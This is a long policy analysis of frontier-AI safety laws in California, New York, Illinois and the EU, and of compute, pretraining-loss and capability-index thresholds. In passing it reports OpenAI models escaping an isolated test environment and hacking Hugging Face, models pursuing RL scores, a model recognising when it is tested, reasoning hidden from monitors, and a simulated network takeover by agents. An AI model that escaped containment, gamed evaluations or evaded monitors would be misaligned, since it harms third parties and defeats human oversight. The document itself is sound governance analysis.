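When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Employees who assess these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.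 Because the company holds most of the evidence, these reports may be the state's best way to learn that a model crossed a threshold.

Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just qualifies as large, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so releasing a model without the promised safeguards might count once, or once for each day the model stayed available. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is also legally unclear what would violate a framework the company wrote itself.

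### New York gave up its ban on unreasonable risk

New York's legislature first passed a much stronger bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would still have written its own safety protocol, but could have broken the law even while following it. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

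Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026) dropped the ban and adopted most of California's wording, including the figure of more than 50 people. The law now covers somewhat smaller disasters but requires much less of developers.

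Hochul had a point, because "unreasonable risk" is a standard, and a developer might have learned only in court that it had misjudged a release. But the amended act specifies what developers must publish without making it any clearer how much risk they may create. The usual objection to a standard, that courts apply it only after the damage is done, was also weaker here because the Attorney General could have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt.

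New York's version is still a little stricter than California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the developers pay for, can make rules to implement the act and require more reporting and publication. The office could plausibly require numbers where a company has given only qualitative descriptions, but it probably couldn't set a minimum capability threshold.

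### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and list of framework topics as the other two states' laws, and its penalties match New York's. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes significantly further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year.

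Audits begin in 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

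An auditor could find that a company promised thorough tests but ran half-hearted ones, which outsiders would struggle to discover. But the audit covers compliance with the statute, so a company that sets a very high threshold and follows it should pass. California also moved toward independent audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The laws establish a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

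### Europe makes the developer justify its thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, whatever it has committed to in its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice and giving the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

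The Code's Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, names the risks that every signatory must address. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Unlike the American laws, the Code sets no threshold for deaths or for damage in dollars.

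For each of these risks, the provider defines "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the provider may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider also writes and justifies acceptance criteria, which set out how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, and may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

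In biology, for instance, a provider might test how much a model improves novices' success at a harmless stand-in for weapons work. An improvement of less than ten percentage points would put the model in tier one, ten to thirty points in tier two, and more than thirty in tier three. The provider's acceptance criterion might allow the release of a tier-two model only if safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse. Once a model reached tier three, the provider would have to define a fourth tier. This requirement keeps providers from running out of thresholds as their models improve, but they could still set every threshold too high.

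The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model, and can conclude that the tiers are not measurable or that the justification is inadequate. It doesn't approve frameworks or license models in advance. The Act lets the Commission demand information, test a model itself, require mitigation, and restrict or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 sought mainly to delay and simplify other parts of the Act, and would keep the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

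The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the regulator has to judge each framework on its merits. If a provider claims that a thirty-point gain on a stand-in task barely raises the chance of a real attack, the AI Office needs people who can critically examine the risk model behind that claim.

### One release under three laws

Suppose the developer in the running example has a framework that requires special safeguards once a model raises novices' success rate by ten percentage points. Its new model raises the rate by twelve points, from 20 to 32 per cent, and the safeguards are not ready. The table shows what happens if the developer releases the model anyway, under SB 53, under New York's act as first passed, and in the EU, where the developer has signed the Code.

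| What the developer does | SB 53 | RAISE Act before amendment | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the threshold at ten and releases without the safeguards | Breach of the duty to comply with its framework | Likely breach of the duty to implement its protocol, and of the ban if the risk is unreasonable | Breach of the Code if its own criteria make the risk unacceptable |
| Raises the threshold to thirty, publishes its reasons, then releases | Probably no breach | Breach if the release creates an unreasonable risk | Breach if it can't justify the new threshold |
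| Deletes the biology threshold, publishes its reasons, then releases | Probably no breach, though open to argument | Breach if the release creates an unreasonable risk | Breach of the Code, which requires tiers for biology |
| Announces that the model gave novices no help | Breach of the ban on false statements | Breach if it knowingly does so in its required documents | Breach if it gives the AI Office the same account |

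Under SB 53, the developer faces the greatest legal risk if it releases the model without changing its framework. Raising the threshold to thirty makes the same release lawful, provided that the developer describes the change and its test results truthfully. The public might then learn of the twelve-point gain, but the statute requires only a summary of the results and doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

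Deleting the threshold is harder to classify. The framework has to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a company could argue that it uses none for biology and has nothing to describe. The Attorney General could reply that help with biological weapons is part of the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, and that a framework with no way to detect such help doesn't comply. That reply is persuasive if the company has dropped biology altogether, but less so if it has replaced the threshold with a paragraph about expert judgement.

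The 30-day allowance creates a further difficulty, because a company could change its threshold, release a dangerous model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. The Attorney General would presumably argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, since the duty is to publish a framework and comply with it. The company would answer that the legislature gave it 30 days to publish the change, and the text supports either reading.

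### Enforcement in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was partly about whether the model had enough autonomy to require extra measures under OpenAI's framework. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help. It also said that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

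The allegation illustrates how hard such a case would be to win. The state would have to prove what an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's own document required. It would then have to prove that the model met the condition in that sentence, when OpenAI itself had run the tests.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different event, in which OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, general laws that long predate SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them,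 and alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet decided the case.

General laws, such as nuisance law, give the state advantages over SB 53. SB 53's only remedy against a developer that breaks its framework is a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which would not force OpenAI to change how it tests models. The hack may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. If an incident injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, it qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 also leaves a company's other legal duties intact, so complying with a framework would not block a nuisance claim.

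The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. This argument concerns reasonable conduct and is close to what New York removed from the RAISE Act. If it succeeds, a court will have set a standard for dangerous testing by Californian developers, but only after the incident.

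### Does the law punish candour?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 does little more than require companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. If that is right, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. For example, a developer that publishes 40 precise commitments and keeps all but two could owe $2 million. A developer that publishes five vague commitments would owe nothing, even if its models were more dangerous, because nobody could show that it had broken any.

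There is some evidence that companies write in the way this incentive would encourage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. But companies had many reasons to write vaguely before any law applied, including uncertainty about what future models would need. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in the second month after SB 53 took effect, citing competition. One case isn't enough to tell whether legal exposure also played a part.

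A company can also separate its ambitions from its legal obligations by putting them in different documents. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, but that document still builds on the Preparedness Framework, so the state may still be able to enforce the older promises. Another company could draft more defensively, with a cautious document for the Attorney General and a bolder one for the public.

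The  penalties are small, which weakens the charge. A company with billions in revenue is unlikely to rewrite its safety policy to avoid a $2 million fine, although the publicity from a lawsuit could cost it much more. Critics who call the law too weak can't also claim that it scares companies into silence, unless companies fear the publicity rather than the fines.

Supporters of these laws can also argue that publication lets outsiders compare companies, so a developer that promises little will look worse than its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that when companies don't explain their changes, observers can't tell a sensible revision from a weakened one. SB 53 makes comparison easier by requiring an explanation. But comparison changes behaviour only if customers, employees or investors care about the result, and a company can still redact details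 to protect trade secrets or security.

The ban on false statements applies whether a company's thresholds are vague or precise. A developer with a very high threshold still can't describe its model as safe if its own tests suggest otherwise. The ban covers anything the company says about catastrophic risk, including statements outside its framework. But it doesn't require a strict threshold, so a company can publish a lax one, truthfully report that its model fell below it and release the model.

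New York's original ban would have removed most of the advantage of promising little, since a company would have been liable for an unreasonable risk whatever its protocol contained. The EU's demand for a justification partly reduces that advantage too, if the AI Office is willing to reject bad justifications. Precise promises would still carry some extra legal risk under either arrangement because they are easier to check, but vague promises would no longer be a defence.

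The remaining argument for SB 53 is that it produces evidence for better rules later. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that generate evidence because so little was available, and the three states require periodic public reports on safety incidents. New York's reports, which begin in 2028, and Illinois's, which begin in 2029, must include any recommended changes to the state's law. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported on 18 September that Newsom had already ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) adds that experts will consider independent audits and a way to shut systems down. The order came two months after the Hugging Face hack, which may have done more to prompt it than anything companies had published under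 SB 53. Agencies that want to write their own limits can at least start from the companies' published thresholds and test summaries, which SB 1047's drafters mostly lacked.

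## What a fixed number can measure: compute, pretraining loss and capability scores

A legislature or agency that wants one limit for every developer needs a quantity that outsiders can check and that means the same thing at every company. Legislators have so far used training compute, and only to decide which models a law covers. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that developers usually keep secret and argued over two alternatives to compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and a capability index combines many test scores into one.

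### Training compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a company rents 25,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, gets 40 per cent of that speed, and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run takes

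25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just under the threshold of 10^26 in the American state laws. Sixteen more days would put it over the American threshold too.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 two months later. According to outside estimates, GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so it was above the EU threshold but below the American one, which would cover only its successors. Neither threshold was based on a finding that a particular danger begins at that level.

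Lawyers mostly defend compute as a simple first filter. The developer knows the figure in advance, and an auditor can check it later against the computing cluster's records. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. Some mistakes are acceptable in a first filter if they can be corrected, and the EU's AI Act allows for that. Using more than 10^25 operations to train a model creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can try to rebut, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it seems just as capable. SB 53 has no equivalent provisions for rebuttal or designation.

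The filter depends on capability rising with the size of the training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that frontier AI laws largely assumed this just as companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which do more of their computation while answering. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released later that year, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor (Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

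On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Whether a model is covered also depends on which stages of training a statute counts. SB 53 counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage in which the model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of RL is therefore covered, though neither stage would be enough alone. However, this clause doesn't bring the Claude models back in. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic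 co-founder, said the company's figure already includes later training.

Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is probably still covered, because one model above the threshold is enough, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes in the same thread that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed it. But the company has to apply its safety framework and publish test summaries at release only for its frontier models. It could lawfully release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without doing either, however capable the model was. A rival that never crossed 10^26 would have no obligations under the statute, whatever its revenue. The EU probably covers more of these models, since its threshold is a tenth as large and the AI Act's preamble also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data.

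McCandlish also warns that a trigger of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish cites the Hugging Face hack as a case that escaped regulation for this reason, but the example is weak. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident could explain that, regardless of the model's training compute.

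Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models. A developer trains a large model, then trains a smaller one on its answers, and the smaller one picks up much of the ability for far less computation. SB 53's clause counts the computation the developer uses on the model and its predecessors, and it is doubtful whether a separate "teacher" model is a predecessor. New York's bill, as first passed, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Competitors can also save computation by copying methods that a leader has already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.

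A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, even if nobody tries to avoid it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 could be matched with about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has urged legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. At the same rate of improvement, that tenfold cut would make up for about two years of progress. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do, so the proposal is not obviously self-serving.

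Kaplan even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run above 10^26. Compute would still matter a great deal, since experiments and synthetic data use it too, but the amount used in a single run would no longer identify the most capable models. Outsiders also had trouble knowing that amount. Before Anthropic's disclosure, public estimates for its models were generally too high.

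### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. For this model it would be 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Evaluators measure perplexity on text kept out of the training data.

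On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

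GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be.

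That uncertainty is one reason to use loss. Evaluators can test only for abilities they have thought of, whereas a falling loss may be a sign that new ones are coming. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, when they can still decide whether to turn the model into an agent. And loss has kept falling long after models neared the maximum score on older benchmarks.

Comparing losses between companies is harder because their models divide text into different tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.80 per token with tokens that average four characters, and another's has a loss of 0.95 with tokens that average five. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per character, 0.19 against 0.20. Loss also depends on the test text. OpenAI uses its own internal codebase, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761,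 while Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 on its own scale, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which model is better.

Microsoft has shown that pretraining loss can be compared across companies' models. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's own test set, with the same tokens. Suleyman called this access to the test set a special case and suggested that companies might in future report loss per byte of text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

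In his reply, Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but not as the basis for a limit. His first reason is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning (RL). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* give the same figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed.

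| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores twelve points higher on capability. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Anthropic tested Claude under its best internal settings and OpenAI's models under public ones, which makes comparisons between the companies doubtful but doesn't affect the one between GPT-4.5 and o3.

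Loss can also move faster than capability. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. According to a METR analysis described by 凤凰网, OpenAI's loss then began to fall four to ten times as fast in 2026, but capability scores did not speed up to match. A regulator who had calculated in 2025 how much capability a 0.01 drop in loss represented would have had to recalculate it a year later.

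Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed limits based on "other measurements" too. Kaplan's figures show that a limit on loss alone would not work, but the proposal OpenAI published was more complex than that. The other two objections matter more to the disagreement.

One problem is that a limit on loss would be easy to game. A developer under such a limit would want its base model to look worse than it is. It could change how training ends, train for something other than next-token prediction, or let the format of its data diverge from the test's, and then recover the lost performance through RL. Customers don't choose models for their low loss, so Kaplan thinks the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter "Z", which has infinite perplexity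 but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require people who can read the training code and retrain the model to recover hidden abilities. Even they might disagree about whether an unusual training method was gaming or ordinary research.

The other objection is that capping pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier RL, which could be more dangerous. Flawed RL tasks can teach a model to pursue a score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan reports that misbehaviour in automated audits fell as Anthropic's latest models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is limited evidence, because it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the best at telling that it was being tested. Pachocki worries about the opposite danger, that models with lower loss can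 do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitors to improve along with the models.

Larsen and colleagues share several of these doubts but still think a cap on loss would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect the rules to improve once a standard exists. They would also limit research on better training methods, because developers would otherwise keep discovering them while the cap held and could use them all at once if it were lifted. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators working inside the company.

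Pretraining loss can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects small reductions near that minimum to bring larger gains in ability. If so, a series of limits spaced 0.05 apart would permit a bigger jump in ability each time as models improve.

### A capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures the finished model. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

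1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Take two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 150, and let *a* be 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73 per cent on the first and 27 on the second. Epoch's method works backwards from such scores to find the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best. Not every model has to take every test, so the index can link old models to new ones through the benchmarks they share.

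The index scores the finished model's answers, so improvements from RL count in full and it can separate o3 from GPT-4o, which pretraining loss can't. It should also be harder to game. Kaplan argues that a company that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie. This argument is more convincing for a model on sale than for one that a company uses only internally, since no customer would notice if the internal model did badly on a test.

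A developer could also lower a model's score by limiting the computation it uses to answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much computation typically raises a reasoning model's score from about 20 per cent to about 80. The effect on the whole index can be much smaller. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.06 and o3-pro, which uses more computation per answer, 147.51. A legal threshold would still have to specify the computation, tools and prompts allowed in the test, or two honest laboratories could get different results for the same model.

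Epoch's estimates also come with ranges. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, released between December 2025 and March 2026, score 155.07, 156.22 and 158.55. A legal threshold of 157 would have fallen within all three models' ranges, so regulators could not have said with confidence which of them had crossed it.

The uncertainty grows as models approach full marks. In the example above, a rise from 50 to 51 per cent on a benchmark implies 0.4 points more capability, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent implies 7 points more. A couple of faulty questions could then decide whether a law applied. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the same problem with METR's measure of how long a programming task a model can complete. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the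 hardest tasks in the set.

Evaluators can add harder benchmarks, but their choice affects which models score well. A new set made up mostly of programming problems, for example, would raise the scores of models built for programming. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the companion notes *Epoch AI*. Kaplan's figures are therefore good evidence about the order in which a loss limit would have covered OpenAI's models, but a regulator couldn't write the figure of 149 into a statute and check it against Epoch's public table.

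### Three numbers compared

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Arithmetic spent on training | Errors in predicting unseen text | Combined results on many benchmarks |
| When the developer knows it | Before training | After pretraining | After training |
| What an outsider needs to check it | Records of chips and running times | The base model, a shared text and a common unit | The finished model, agreed tests and a fixed computing budget |
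| An easy way to stay under a limit | Distil a larger model | Make the base model predict worse, then repair it with RL | Test the model with little time to think |
| How it ages | The same number allows more ability each year | Small improvements may come to mean more | Models approach full marks and need new tests |

Compute, pretraining loss and the capability index do not measure any specific dangerous ability. OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, "does not directly correspond to a task we care about". The index is easier to mistake for a measure of danger because it is based on actual tasks, but its formula gives each model a single capability, *C*, for every subject. Suppose two developers train models that both score 150, but one developer removes research on pathogens from its training data. In the trial of novices, that model might raise the success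 rate by two percentage points and the other by twelve, yet a threshold on the index would treat them identically.

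## Deriving a common minimum for dangerous capabilities

In April 2026 two new models completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network, but only one triggered a safety threshold. The test, a practice range called TLO, requires an AI agent to complete 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed it as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had appeared two weeks earlier, finished in six of ten attempts in the latest evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, and in three of ten in an earlier one. Its results triggered no threshold in Anthropic's policy, which had dropped its cyber category in February.

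*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which Wilber Sean Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues published in July 2026, uses this case to argue for a common minimum. Every developer would run the same test and add safeguards at the same result, though any developer could choose to be stricter. The paper is the most developed attempt so far to work out what the minimum should be. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and reaches a different kind of answer for each.

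The April case is slightly ambiguous. Anthropic had no threshold committing it to safeguards, but it may have had safeguards anyway, since a company can restrict a model without one. Still, nobody outside the company could have predicted from its policy what six completions would lead to. OpenAI's threshold doesn't mention TLO either, so its staff had to judge that two completions amounted to automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The scores also don't establish that Mythos was the better attacker. If the two models were equally able, a gap as wide as two completions against six would occur about one time in six, and both models completed 22 steps on average.

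### Expected harm from cyberattacks

To compare OpenAI's cyber threshold, which concerns ability, with Google's, which concerns harm, Anterola and colleagues convert ability into expected harm. For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The harm a model adds is the total with the model minus the total without it.

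They then multiply the result by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a public API (an online service open to any customer) and 2 if anyone can download the model's weights. Filters on the public API lower it to about 0.5. For a service limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for state agencies, which can pose as legitimate users.

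Their entry for ransomware attacks on large companies shows how the calculation works. They start from 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of harm per success. A model as capable as Mythos, on a public API, adds a tenth as many attempts again, and 60 per cent of the new ones succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Ten entries of this kind add up to $67.9 billion.

Most of these numbers are the researchers' own assumptions, as they acknowledge. The main exception is the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI, $500 billion a year, which they took from an outside estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses in the ten entries so that the baseline would total $500 billion. They also assumed the growth in attempts and all the release multipliers.

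The 60 per cent success rate comes from Mythos completing a practice range in six of ten attempts, which is weak evidence about attacks on real companies. The paper also estimates the rate by multiplying the odds of getting through each phase of an attack, and gets 8.4 per cent, which would cut the ransomware entry from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. But the entry counts only new attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 per cent, that would add another $20 billion.

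Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Even with the lowest baseline, their estimate is $13.6 billion. They take the $1 billion figure from SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, whereas most of the harm in their estimate comes from a huge number of small crimes.

The total for access by vetted customers is $0.32 billion, below the reference figure, but that result depends entirely on the assumed multipliers. If vetting let through one-twentieth of ransomware gangs' use, rather than the assumed one-hundredth or so, the total would pass $1 billion. The paper treats the result as a target for auditors. A developer would have to show that its vetting, monitoring and security remove about 98.5 per cent of the exposure that public access would create.

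The dollar estimate does little to justify the paper's proposed threshold. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other crimes by less sophisticated attackers. By the same method, a model that failed the TLO test every time would still add $49.9 billion. These figures imply that the failing model should also be kept off a public API, yet it would stay below the threshold. The researchers say that their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures and base it instead on the observation that no model before 2026 had completed the range. A first completion marks a change in ability and is a good reason to examine a model closely, but it doesn't correspond to a level of harm that anyone has judged to be too much.

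### How many successes are more than zero?

Under the proposed cyber minimum, a developer must apply "enhanced safeguards" once its model's rate of full completions is distinguishable from zero. Each attempt gets 100 million tokens, the software around the model stays fixed, and the testers register the number of attempts in advance.

To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, Anterola and colleagues add a statistical condition. Testers calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of true success rates that fit the observed result, and the lower end of the range must be above zero. With 95 per cent confidence, the lower end for one success in *n* attempts is the rate *p* at which

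1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025.

For ten attempts, *p* is about 0.25 per cent. It would still be above zero after one success in a thousand attempts, because a model whose true success rate was zero could never succeed. The condition therefore adds nothing to the rule, since one completion always meets it, even when that completion is the lucky run the condition was meant to guard against.

The number of attempts matters much more, and the proposal does not set it. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would register as few attempts as possible.

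The condition would make a difference if the lower end had to exceed a positive figure, such as 5 per cent. A model would then need three completions in ten attempts to cross. Mythos would have crossed on either of its evaluations, but GPT-5.5, with two completions, would not have. The researchers avoided such a figure because someone would have to defend it. Leaving it out is an advantage in a negotiation, but they then have to accept that one run can decide the outcome.

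Failing all ten attempts is also weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. The paper lists models with no completions in ten attempts as having a success rate below 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that result extends to 31 per cent. Testers would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end of the interval below 5 per cent. A cautious legislator might require safeguards until a developer has recorded that many, though running 72 attempts would be expensive at 100 million tokens each.

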